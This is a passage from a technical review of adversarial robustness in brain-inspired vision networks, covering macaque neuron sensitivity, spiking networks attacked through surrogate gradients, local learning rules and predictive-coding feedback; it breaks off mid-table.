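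This is a transfer attack, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound. As the model improved between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7-fold.

Units in the last layer before the classifier of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the researchers attacked these networks with full knowledge of their weights and 100 restarts. A better attack on the monkey could only widen the difference between these two networks and the IT sites.

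All the sites responded to perturbations with an L2 norm as small as 1, which is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. Fifty people who compared clean and perturbed images of this kind detected the difference 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also perturbed images from the categories to which a site responded least. At an average L2 norm of about 4, these images drove the site as strongly as its preferred category did. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each value by fewer than three brightness levels. At a norm of 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. Most of these images still did not look like anything from the preferred category.

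Monkeys may still identify the images correctly, because each attack aimed at one site, while recognition presumably depends on a large population of neurons. An attacker would have to push many of them in a consistent direction with a single perturbation. Guo, Lee and colleagues suggest that the population, or a later area that receives its signals, may correct errors in individual neurons. They also allow that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems. The results come from 21 sites in one animal, but they weaken the assumption that copying the activity of individual neurons would make a network more robust than adversarial training already does.

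### Robust networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists also use networks as models of the brain, using a readout to predict neural responses from a network's features. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) built such models for three human visual areas that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They used fMRI recordings from four people and compared 14 pretrained networks with several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

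On ordinary images, all the models predicted brain responses about equally well. But perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, too small for people to notice in pilot tests, could drastically change a standard network's predictions. For example, perturbing a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. The predictions of adversarially trained networks changed much less under perturbation.

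Perturbations computed on one standard network also rarely affected the others, so networks that agreed on ordinary images depended on different small details. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred somewhat better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger perturbations, the ones these networks produced for the face area made the image look more or less like a face, while those from standard networks still looked like noise.

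They conclude that adversarially trained networks are better models of the brain, but they collected no new recordings and did not show the altered images to anyone in a scanner. They assume that real responses barely change under imperceptible perturbations, whereas the macaque experiment found that some neurons do respond to them. The macaque results still support their conclusion, because standard networks were far more sensitive than real IT neurons and adversarially trained networks were close to them.

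*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks predict V1 responses better than standard ones do. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024), adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network modelled neurons' responses to naturalistic images. Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) found that a standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted macaque IT about equally well, but that images designed using the two networks differed in how well they controlled the neurons. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people.

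### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

Adversarial training makes networks more like the brain without using any brain data. The correlation between robustness and similarity to the brain could therefore arise because robustness increases similarity, but it would look the same if similarity increased robustness. A third property could also affect both. For example, a network that ignores unpredictable fine detail gives an attacker less to exploit, and it may also predict neural responses better if neurons ignore the same detail.

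Such a correlation can be misleading. In the frequency experiments, reliance on the middle band had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, but robustness fell when Shao and colleagues increased that reliance directly. VOneNet also gives reason for caution, because removing its noise eliminated most of its robustness but left its match to V1 about the same.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change how closely a network resembles the brain and then measure its robustness. The added loss for matching brain recordings also changes the network in other ways, so shuffled data are a useful control. In the mouse experiment, the shuffled target produced about half the gain of the real one, and shuffled EEG also helped. Like other forms of regularisation, a second task can constrain a network's features even when its target is meaningless.

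The fMRI networks provide the strongest evidence that the recordings have a causal effect, because their gains disappeared when the responses were paired with the wrong images. This control shows that the correct arrangement of images matters, but not that the arrangement has to come from a brain. Testing that would require training a network on an equally detailed arrangement from another source, such as people's similarity judgements or the features of an adversarially trained network.

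## Spiking networks under attack

Spiking networks replace a standard network's units, whereas training on brain recordings changes only its weights. Engineers value spiking networks mainly because they could save energy. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites 102 millijoules per CIFAR-10 image for a spiking network and 1,035 for a standard one. Several groups have also reported that spikes make a network harder to fool. Many of those reports relied on attacks with poorly approximated gradients, and measured robustness has fallen as the approximations have improved.

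### From images to spikes

The most common model of a spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total, the membrane potential, which changes with incoming spikes and leaks away between them. At each time step $t$ it computes

$$u_t=\tau v_{t-1}+\sum_i w_i s_{i,t},\qquad s_t=H(u_t-\theta),\qquad v_t=u_t(1-s_t).$$

$s_{i,t}$ is 1 if input neuron $i$ fires at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of its connection. The leak factor $\tau$ is the share of the potential that remains from one step to the next. $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, so the neuron fires when its potential $u_t$ reaches the threshold $\theta$. The last equation resets the potential to zero after a spike. Some versions subtract $\theta$ instead, so any excess carries over. With $\tau=1$ nothing leaks, and the unit is a plain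 integrate-and-fire neuron.

For example, with $\tau=0.9$, $\theta=1$ and a steady input of 0.40, the potential climbs to 0.40, 0.76 and 1.084, so the neuron fires at the third step and resets. Any steady input between 0.37 and 0.52 produces the same spikes, but an input of 0.36 delays the first spike to the fourth step.

The neurons in the last layer usually add up their inputs over all $T$ time steps without firing, and a softmax turns the totals into confidences.

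Ordinary images contain no spikes, so the network needs a way to encode them. In direct coding, the first layer receives the unchanged pixel values at every time step. In Poisson coding, a pixel with value $p$ between 0 and 1 fires at each step with probability $p$. Its firing rate over $T$ steps is then $p$ on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}.$$

For a mid-grey pixel ($p=0.5$), the standard deviation of the encoded value is 0.05 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 2,500. The usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so at 100 steps the standard deviation is larger than the biggest change an attacker may make to the pixel.

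Designers obtain spiking networks in two main ways. In conversion, they train a standard network, copy its weights and set the thresholds so that the firing rates approximate the original ReLU outputs. In direct training, they unroll the spiking network over its time steps and backpropagate through all of them, which requires a substitute for the derivative of $H$. Many designers combine the two by training a converted network further.

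### The claim of inherent robustness

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, compared standard networks with two kinds of spiking network that used Poisson coding. One kind was produced by conversion alone and ran for 2,500 time steps. The other was trained further after conversion and ran for 100 or 200 steps. They tested the networks on images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using FGSM and seven-step PGD attacks, both at 8/255.

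Sharmin and colleagues got their clearest result from transfer attacks, in which they computed the perturbations on a separately trained standard network. Spiking networks that were trained further after conversion were the most accurate in every test, while those that were only converted did about as well as standard networks. In white-box attacks, the networks with further training beat the standard ones by 2 to 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but did worse on CIFAR-100.

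Sharmin and colleagues proposed these causes:

- Discrete input. Poisson coding turns each pixel into a series of ones and zeros, and fewer time steps make this representation coarser. The directly trained networks became more robust with fewer steps. The converted networks did not, which Sharmin and colleagues put down to the large number of steps averaging out the coarseness.
- The threshold. A ReLU passes a change in its input on in proportion, whereas a spiking neuron can absorb it.
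- The leak. A neuron with a stronger leak forgets more of each perturbation, and the networks became more robust as the leak increased.

Later evidence suggests that the benefit of fewer time steps depends on Poisson coding. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) tested networks with direct coding and found that using fewer steps lowered clean accuracy without significantly improving accuracy under attack. Poisson coding adds random noise to the input, and fewer steps mean more noise, so the effect may resemble that of the noise in VOneNet. A good attack on such a network uses EOT over many random encodings. The algorithm that Sharmin and colleagues describe computes each gradient from a single run, although that run covers 100 or more random time steps.

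The threshold can increase the effect of a perturbation as well as reduce it. In the example above, lowering the input from 0.43 to 0.40 has no effect, but lowering it from 0.38 to 0.35 cuts the firing rate by a quarter. Thresholds may well absorb random changes on average, but an attacker can look for neurons whose input is close to a point where the firing rate jumps.

The transfer results are also weak evidence of robustness. Xu and colleagues tested spiking networks on images perturbed using standard networks. A directly trained spiking ResNet misclassified only about 15% of the images perturbed using a standard VGG-16 or ResNet-20, but 92% of those perturbed using its own weights. It was still vulnerable, but to different perturbations than the standard networks were. Converted networks misclassified up to 99% of the images perturbed using standard networks, presumably because they inherit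 their weights from such networks. This could explain why conversion alone gave no advantage in Sharmin and colleagues' transfer tests.

### How the surrogate decides the measured robustness

A spike has no usable derivative. In the example above, any input between 0.37 and 0.52 gives the same spikes, so the derivative is zero throughout that range, and the output jumps at either end. Direct training therefore replaces the derivative of $H$ in the backward pass with a surrogate gradient, a smooth function that peaks near the threshold. White-box attackers use the same substitution, which is an instance of BPDA.

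One such function is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, which *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses as the starting point for an attack:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\Big(-\frac{(u-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For a neuron whose potential is one unit from the threshold, this slope is about 0.24 if $\sigma=1$ but only about 0.000007 if $\sigma=0.2$. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one such slope and by the weights. Along a path of ten neurons that are all one unit from their thresholds, the product of the slopes is about $7\times10^{-7}$ with the wider surrogate and $5\times10^{-52}$ with the narrower one. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the second number to zero, so this path contributes nothing to the attack.

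A surrogate can also be too wide. With $\sigma=10$, the slope is about 0.04 both at the threshold and one unit away from it. The gradient doesn't vanish, but it hardly distinguishes neurons that are about to fire from those that are not, so it may point in the wrong direction.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured both effects on an adversarially trained spiking VGG-16 with 89.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attacked it using FGSM at 8/255 with a triangular surrogate, which falls to zero at a set distance from the threshold, and varied only that distance.

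| Distance at which the surrogate reaches zero | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.04% |
| 0.5 | 54.87% |
| 1 | 54.81% |
| 2 | 68.01% |
| 3 | 75.65% |

Every row uses the same network and budget. A researcher who tried only a distance of 0.25 would conclude that the network was almost immune to FGSM.

### Seven surrogates compared

Xu and colleagues tested seven common surrogate functions on many spiking networks with direct coding. They ran Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, and changed only the surrogate in the backward pass. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify. In the table, the budget is 0.031, about 8/255, for CIFAR images and 0.0062, about 1.6/255, for ImageNet. The HIRE networks were trained with the method from *HIRE-SNN*, which adds crafted perturbations to the training images.

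| Surrogate | Undefended VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | HIRE VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | HIRE VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Undefended ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| Gaussian | 90.6% | 80.7% | 95.8% | 69.9% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 80.7% | 95.9% | 72.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 65.8% | 37.9% | 61.2% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 69.1% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 31.3% | 26.2% | 81.2% |
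| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 93.6% | 80.8% | 67.4% |

The undefended VGG-16 seems to resist more than four in five attacks that use the fast sigmoid as the surrogate, but it resists about one in twenty that use the arctangent. Xu and colleagues point out that training is much less sensitive to the choice of surrogate, and many surrogates can train an accurate network. A surrogate that trains a network well may therefore still be a poor one for attacking it.

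The shapes of the two functions may explain this. The arctangent surrogate has a slope of 1 at the threshold and 0.09 one unit away, while the fast sigmoid has slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, so its slope differs less between neurons near the threshold and those further away. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fast sigmoid was the most effective of the seven surrogates on the HIRE network for CIFAR-10. The piecewise exponential did worst on both HIRE networks and best on ImageNet. No surrogate was reliably the best, so an attacker has to try several.

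For the HIRE networks, Xu and colleagues also tried a surrogate based on the time since a neuron last fired. Attacks using it succeeded on 98.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, more than with any of the seven other surrogates, but on only 68.0% of the CIFAR-100 images. HIRE training therefore provided almost no protection at this budget, although an attack with a badly chosen surrogate would have made it seem more effective.

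Temporal information concentration, another training method designed for spikes, controls how much information each time step carries. Auto-PGD succeeded on at least 99% of the images against networks trained this way, whichever surrogate it used. Adversarial training methods borrowed from standard networks gave the best results. Against a spiking ResNet-18 trained on perturbed images, with many extra synthetic ones, the attack succeeded on 56.0% of the images with the most effective surrogate and 34.1% with the least effective. The network's clean accuracy was only 66.8%, so its robust accuracy under the most effective surrogate was about 29%.

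Xu and colleagues then designed an attack that tries several surrogates at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They tested it on pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks, counting a success when the same image fooled both, and report that it was about three times as effective as Auto-PGD. The attack also combines the two networks' gradients, and some of the gain comes from that rather than from switching surrogates.

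### Firing rates and ensembles of surrogates

In 2023, Bu, Ding and colleagues proposed rate gradient approximation (RGA), an attack that relies less on individual spikes. It works with each neuron's average firing rate,

$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t.$$

Over eight time steps, for example, a neuron's firing rate can take nine values, while its output at a single step can take only two. The rate therefore changes more smoothly with the input, but it discards the timing of the spikes. Hao, Bu and colleagues later combined rate and timing in an attack called HART.

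In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) ran each attack repeatedly with different surrogates and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. Earlier tests of defended spiking networks had mostly used only the surrogate that the network was trained with.

Schmolli and colleagues used a version with 19 ways of computing the gradient. Sixteen are triangular, exponential or rectangular surrogates of different widths and heights. The others treat the spike function as the identity, pass the gradient through average firing rates, or replace the spiking neurons with ReLUs in the backward pass. On the network from the table of triangular surrogates, accuracy under FGSM was 54.81% with the surrogate used in training, 50.40% with the most effective of the 19, and 41.1% with all 19 together. The nine-point gap between the last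 two figures shows that different surrogates succeed on different images, so even the best single surrogate misses many perturbations that FGSM could have found.

The ensemble was also a stronger attack than RGA. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, an adversarially trained spiking network kept 16.4% accuracy at 4/255 under RGA and 8.9% under the ensemble, both with ten PGD steps. The ensemble benefits from making many attempts per image, but a real attacker could do the same.

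Ten steps may still be too few. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Schmolli and colleagues found that accuracy under the ensemble fell from 27.9% after ten steps to 26.2% after 20 and 25.4% after 40. They reasonably take this steady decline as a sign that the gradients are reliable, but it also means the ten-step accuracies are slightly too high.

### Surrogates that adapt to the network

An ensemble uses a fixed list of surrogates, which may not include one that suits the network. The 2025 potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) attack starts from the Gaussian surrogate and chooses its width by measuring the network.

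The derivation begins by moving a neuron's potential up and down by a random amount $z\delta$ and recording how its output changes:

$$G=\frac{H(u+z\delta-\theta)-H(u-z\delta-\theta)}{2\delta}\,z.$$

If $|z\delta|$ is smaller than the distance to the threshold, both terms are equal and $G$ is zero. Otherwise the neuron fires in only one of the two cases, and $G$ is $|z|/2\delta$. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $G$ is exactly the Gaussian surrogate with width $\delta$. PDSG sets $\delta$ to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the membrane potentials while the network runs, so the surrogate is wider where potentials vary more. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar idea to defeat k-winners-take-all, but they sampled whole images, while PDSG has a formula for each neuron.

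Most membrane potentials lie below the threshold, so a surrogate gradient centred on the threshold gives too much weight to neurons that haven't fired. PDSG corrects this by moving the centre up by $0.5\sigma$.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* compares PDSG with RGA, HART and the surrogate used in training. The table gives attack success at 8/255.

| Network and attack | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
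|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 52.36% | 45.80% | 46.72% | 79.56% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 99.81% | 92.47% | 98.64% | 100.00% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 28.23% | 46.50% | 59.56% | 62.16% |
| ResNet-18 with Poisson coding, CIFAR-10, PGD | 39.66% | 35.78% | 42.30% | 39.98% |
| Spiking transformer, ImageNet, PGD | 99.89% | 2.84% | 99.98% | 100.00% |

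The 100% success rate on ImageNet improves only slightly on PGD with the training surrogate, which already succeeded on 99.89% of the images. But it shows that an attacker can break the network without knowing which surrogate its designer used. Published models often don't include that information, because the network doesn't need a surrogate to classify images.

PDSG made a much bigger difference on the adversarially trained network. PGD succeeded on 28.23% of the images with the training surrogate and 62.16% with PDSG, which implies robust accuracies of about 65% and 34%. Nearly half of the apparent robustness under the training surrogate was therefore an artefact of that surrogate.

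PDSG is not always the strongest attack. At the smaller budget of 2/255, HART with PGD succeeded on 91.41% of ImageNet images, compared with 87.43% for PDSG. HART also led on CIFAR-100, with 86.95% against 78.50%. RGA's very low figure on ImageNet is probably because the attack is poorly suited to the spiking transformer, since every other method broke the network almost completely.

The network with Poisson coding is the strongest remaining candidate for inherent robustness, because every attack failed on more than half of its images and it had no adversarial training. But its clean accuracy was 76.98%, compared with 94.72% for the ResNet-18 with direct coding. It also ran for only four time steps so, by the formula given earlier, a mid-grey pixel's firing rate has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attacker's budget. The gradient can therefore change greatly from one run to the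 next, but the PGD formula in the paper uses only one gradient per attack step. The network's results are weak evidence that spikes provide robustness until someone attacks it with gradients averaged over many encodings and compares it with a standard network trained on equally noisy images.

With direct coding, attack success didn't depend on the number of time steps, while clean accuracy rose with more steps. This agrees with *HIRE-SNN* and is further evidence that using fewer time steps does not in itself protect a spiking network.

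In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (CVPR 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues analysed how strongly different surrogates make the gradient vanish, then introduced the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG). At each iteration of the attack, ASSG adjusts its shape to the inputs that the neurons receive. It is designed to be sharp enough to be accurate but wide enough to keep the gradient from vanishing. The researchers combined it with SA-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size so that the attack converges even when the gradients are imprecise.

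Wang and colleagues report substantially higher attack success across several adversarial training methods, network architectures and types of spiking neuron. They conclude that the robustness of current spiking networks has been "significantly overestimated". The earlier attacks support this conclusion, since each also found perturbations that standard practice had missed. Published robustness figures for spiking networks are therefore best read together with the surrogate used to obtain them.

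### Attacks on event cameras

Some spiking networks receive their input from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete images. Many of these networks use binary frames, where each value is either 0 or 1. An attacker can change a value only by flipping it, so the attack budget limits the number of flips.

The PDSG paper includes the sparse dynamic attack for this case. The attack uses the gradient to pick the most promising values, then flips each one on the real network to see how much the loss changes. It adds the flips that help until the network makes a mistake, then undoes any that were unnecessary. The trial flips matter because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip changes a value by its full range.

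On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a spiking ResNet-18 on 82 of 100 images with fewer than 800 flips each (0.24% of the input). Without a limit on flips, it succeeded on all 100, with a median of 303. SpikeFool, an earlier attack, also fooled the network every time but needed a median of 491. Small perturbations can therefore still work on spiking input, although these results can't be compared directly with those for an L-infinity budget.

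### Networks trained by local rules

Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Many neuroscientists consider this implausible in a brain, where a neuron has no obvious access to the strength of connections further along the path. Local learning rules avoid the problem by using fixed random numbers in the backward pass. In feedback alignment, a random matrix replaces each layer's weights in the backward pass. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through a separate random matrix. Local error learning gives each layer its own small classification task with random output weights.

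In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) found that such networks appear more robust than ones trained by backpropagation. The attacks used the learning rule's own backward pass, including its random matrices, so they followed the wrong gradient.

The two-input classifier from earlier sections, with its score of $3x_1-2x_2-0.3$, shows how this protects a network. With the true gradient and a budget of 0.05, FGSM changed the classifier's answer for the input (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the classifier keeps its weights of 3 and −2, but the backward pass uses the random numbers 1 and 2 in their place. FGSM then lowers both inputs to 0.45, where the score is 0.15 and the classifier is still correct, so the attack fails.

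Lin and Sengupta confirmed this with a small spiking network trained by backpropagation. They replaced the weights in the attacker's backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. FGSM became less effective with each replacement, up to four layers, even though the attacked network stayed the same.

Their remedy, which they call a hybrid attack, works as follows:

1. Build a second spiking network with the same layout but an ordinary backward pass.
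2. Copy the weights of the locally trained network into it.
3. Compute the gradient on the copy by backpropagation through time, using a surrogate for the spikes.
4. Use this gradient in FGSM or PGD, and test the perturbed images on the original network.

The hybrid attack is an ordinary white-box attack, although Lin and Sengupta describe it as exploiting the way perturbations transfer from one network to another. The copy has the same weights and neurons as the original, so it should give the same answers. The earlier attacks failed because they relied on the rule that trained the network rather than on the function the network computes, and an attacker does not have to use the training rule.

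The hybrid attack was the most effective on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and event-camera recordings of gestures. It also worked better on non-spiking networks trained by the same rules, which confirms that random feedback, not spikes, had hidden the gradient. The attack also worked in a transfer setting, where the attacker knew the network's layout but not its weights.

These experiments expose the problem better than they measure the networks' robustness. The CIFAR-10 networks had only four weight layers before the output, and their clean accuracy ranged from 63% to 77%. PGD took three steps of 0.07 (about 18/255), but the budget on CIFAR-10 was at most 16/255, so a single step could overshoot it, leaving little room to refine the attack gradually.

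Lin and Sengupta also found that the hybrid FGSM attack harmed standard networks more than spiking ones, and attributed this to the discrete activity of spiking neurons. But the attack used exact gradients for the standard networks and surrogate gradients for the spiking ones, so the difference may just be due to a stronger attack on the standard networks.

### Adversarial training with and without spikes

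Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for spiking networks, because every attack step has to pass forwards and backwards through all the time steps. Researchers have therefore often used weak one-step attacks during training. To reduce this computation, Özdenizci and Legenstein first train a standard network adversarially, copy its weights into a spiking one, and then adjust the weights and firing thresholds with a shorter period of adversarial training. Their results challenged the common view, based partly on the work of Sharmin and colleagues, that converted networks are less robust than directly trained ones.

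Schmolli and colleagues extended the method to networks with most of their connections removed, which also allows a fairly direct comparison with standard networks. The table shows three versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each with 90% of its connections removed. All three were trained against perturbations of up to 2/255. For the spiking networks, the Auto-PGD figures come from the ensemble of surrogates.

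| Test | Standard | Spiking, converted | Spiking, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.3% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Auto-PGD, 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 54.7% |
| Auto-PGD, 4/255 | 57.9% | 47.9% | 34.2% |
| Auto-PGD, 8/255 | 19.3% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 500 queries | 61.1% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| Square Attack, 8/255, 5,000 queries | 32.7% | 36.3% | 33.9% |

The standard network was 17 points more accurate than the converted spiking one at the perturbation budget used in training. The spiking network was slightly more accurate at 8/255, but it had received 80 extra epochs of adversarial training after conversion.

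Schmolli and colleagues consider Square Attack the fairer test because it uses no gradients and runs the same way on both kinds of network. After 5,000 queries, the converted network led by 3.6 points. In a second pair of networks, with the removed connections distributed differently across the layers, the spiking network led 42.2% to 37.0%.

The results for the spiking network trained from scratch cast doubt on this advantage. It kept only 7.1% accuracy under Auto-PGD but 33.9% under Square Attack, slightly more than the standard network's 32.7%. Square Attack evidently misses many more adversarial perturbations on this spiking network than on the standard one. One possible reason is that the attack relies on small improvements in the output scores, which can disappear when spiking neurons absorb small changes. A lead of a few points under Square Attack therefore doesn't establish that a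 spiking network is more robust.

The TinyImageNet results are less favourable to spiking networks. With all connections in place, the standard network had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and the spiking network 58.0%, so neither had gained robustness by giving up clean accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, PGD | 39.6% | 23.5% |
| Spiking network, RGA | 34.7% | 16.4% |
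| Spiking network, PGD with surrogate ensemble | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The ensemble makes more attempts than the single PGD attack on the standard network, so the largest gap isn't a fair measure. But the spiking network was also less accurate under RGA alone, even though RGA relied on approximate gradients and the attack on the standard network had exact ones.

A converted network's robustness depends heavily on the standard network it came from. Schmolli and colleagues trained the original network against perturbations of 8/255 and gave more weight to robustness. With 90% of its connections removed, the converted network's accuracy under the PGD ensemble with perturbations of that size rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%. A standard WideResNet from 2018 kept 44.04% accuracy under stronger attacks on RobustBench, though it is a larger network.

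The main remaining advantage of spiking networks is lower energy use. A spiking neuron needs only additions when a spike arrives, while a standard unit also needs multiplications, and in Schmolli and colleagues' full network only about an eighth of the possible spikes occurred. Removing 99% of the connections cut estimated energy use by a factor of 8.6 compared with the full spiking network, while keeping 85.2% clean accuracy and 22.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. Schmolli and colleagues chose not to estimate the saving over an equally robust standard network, because the result would depend on how much energy they assumed additions and multiplications use.

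## Feedback and predictive coding

In most of the networks described so far, signals pass in one direction, from the image to the answer. The visual cortex also has many connections that run from later areas back to earlier ones. Predictive coding is a theory of what these connections do, and Rao and Ballard gave it its best-known form in 1999. A higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, the lower layer sends back the prediction error, and the higher layer adjusts its activity to reduce that error. The cycle repeats several times for each image.

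Feedback might undo adversarial perturbations by replacing an altered input with what the network would normally expect. Several groups have tested this idea. Prediction has other uses, such as estimating uncertainty or pretraining the oscillator network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

### The update rule

Let $x$ be the image, $r_1$ the activity of the first layer and $r_2$ that of the second. The first layer predicts the image as $U_1r_1$, and the second predicts the first as $U_2r_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are feedback weights. The prediction errors are

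$$e_0=x-U_1r_1,\qquad e_1=r_1-U_2r_2.$$

The network keeps its weights fixed and changes its activity to reduce the total squared error, $E=\tfrac12\|e_0\|^2+\tfrac12\|e_1\|^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$r_1\leftarrow r_1+\eta\,(U_1^{\top}e_0-e_1),\qquad r_2\leftarrow r_2+\eta\,U_2^{\top}e_1.$$

The first layer's activity thus moves towards values that explain the image better, but also towards the prediction from the layer above. This version leaves out the nonlinear functions and the separate weights for the two errors that Rao and Ballard's model includes.

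For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.4, and the network has one unit in each layer, all weights equal to 1 and $\eta=0.2$. Both units start at zero. In the first step, the pixel errors add up to 1.2, so $r_1$ rises by 0.24, while $r_2$ stays at zero because $e_1$ is still zero. In the second step, the pixel errors add up to 0.72 and $e_1$ is 0.24, so $r_1$ rises by 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.24) = 0.096 and $r_2$ by 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048.

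| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Pixel errors $e_0$ | $e_1$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 |
| After step 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.56, 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.198 |
| After step 2 | 0.336 | 0.048 | 0.464, 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.151 |
| Settled | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.040 |

Both units settle at the average of the two pixels. Changing the image to (0.9, 0.3) therefore doesn't change their settled activity, but changing it to (0.9, 0.5) raises both units to 0.7. With $n$ pixels, averaging reduces independent random noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who raises every pixel by $\varepsilon$ raises the average by the full $\varepsilon$. Real networks fit far more complicated patterns, but the same difference between random noise and attacks applies, so good results on noisy images are weak evidence of robustness to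 attack.

### Attacking a network that runs in steps

A white-box attacker can unroll the feedback by treating each update as another layer and backpropagating through all of them. If $r_2$ is the network's output in the example above, its gradient with respect to each pixel is zero after one step, 0.04 after two and 0.5 once the activity has settled. An attacker who differentiates through too few steps can therefore miss most of the effect of a perturbation.

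Unrolling has its own problems. Over many steps the gradient can vanish, as Athalye and colleagues found for other defences that run in loops, and any activation function that jumps makes it unreliable. If the activity settles completely, the attacker can avoid the steps altogether. The gradient of $E$ with respect to the activity $r$ is then zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{dr}{dx}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial r^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial r\,\partial x},$$

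which is 0.5 for both units in the example. Networks that stop after a few steps have no such shortcut.

The attack that takes the least compute targets only the first forward pass, before any feedback, in the hope that the perturbation will still work after feedback. This is close to a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against a different function from the one that gives the final answer.

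### CNN-F

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, added a feedback pathway to a convolutional network and called the result CNN-F. It classifies an image as follows:

1. The first few layers turn the image into features $h$, and the remaining layers compute class scores from them in the ordinary way.
2. The feedback pathway runs from the scores back down and generates features $g$ that fit the current answer.
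3. The network moves $h$ a little towards $g$, using $h\leftarrow h+\eta(g-h)$ with $\eta=0.1$ in the main experiments.
4. It runs the later layers again on the new $h$, also moving their activity towards the generated features, and updates the scores.

After two updates, 81% of $h$ still comes from the first pass, so the correction is mild. From the second pass on, CNN-F also replaces the ReLU with a function that depends on the feedback. This function is an ordinary ReLU unless the feedback is negative, in which case it first flips the sign of its input. A unit with an input of 2 therefore outputs 2 or 0, and a tiny change in the feedback can switch it between the two, a jump similar to those in k-winners-take-all.

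Huang and colleagues first trained small networks on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. CNN-F was more accurate than the same network without feedback under FGSM and 40-step PGD, and training with more feedback steps increased the gain. Attacking the final output through every step was less effective than attacking the first pass alone, so they reported results for the first-pass attack. They explained that the full attack had to approximate the gradients of the switching functions and backpropagate through a network several times deeper.

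This explanation is plausible, but it also describes gradient masking. The full attack targets the output that determines the network's answer, so with good gradients it should do at least as well as an attack that ignores the feedback. Neither attack can therefore establish how robust the feedback makes the network.

The main test combined CNN-F with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The base network was a WideResNet-40-2, and CNN-F ran two feedback steps. Huang and colleagues attacked with both PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed images and needs no backpropagation. They took CNN-F's prediction from the last step or from the scores averaged over all steps. The table gives mean accuracy over three training runs.

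| Attack | Without feedback | CNN-F, last step | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
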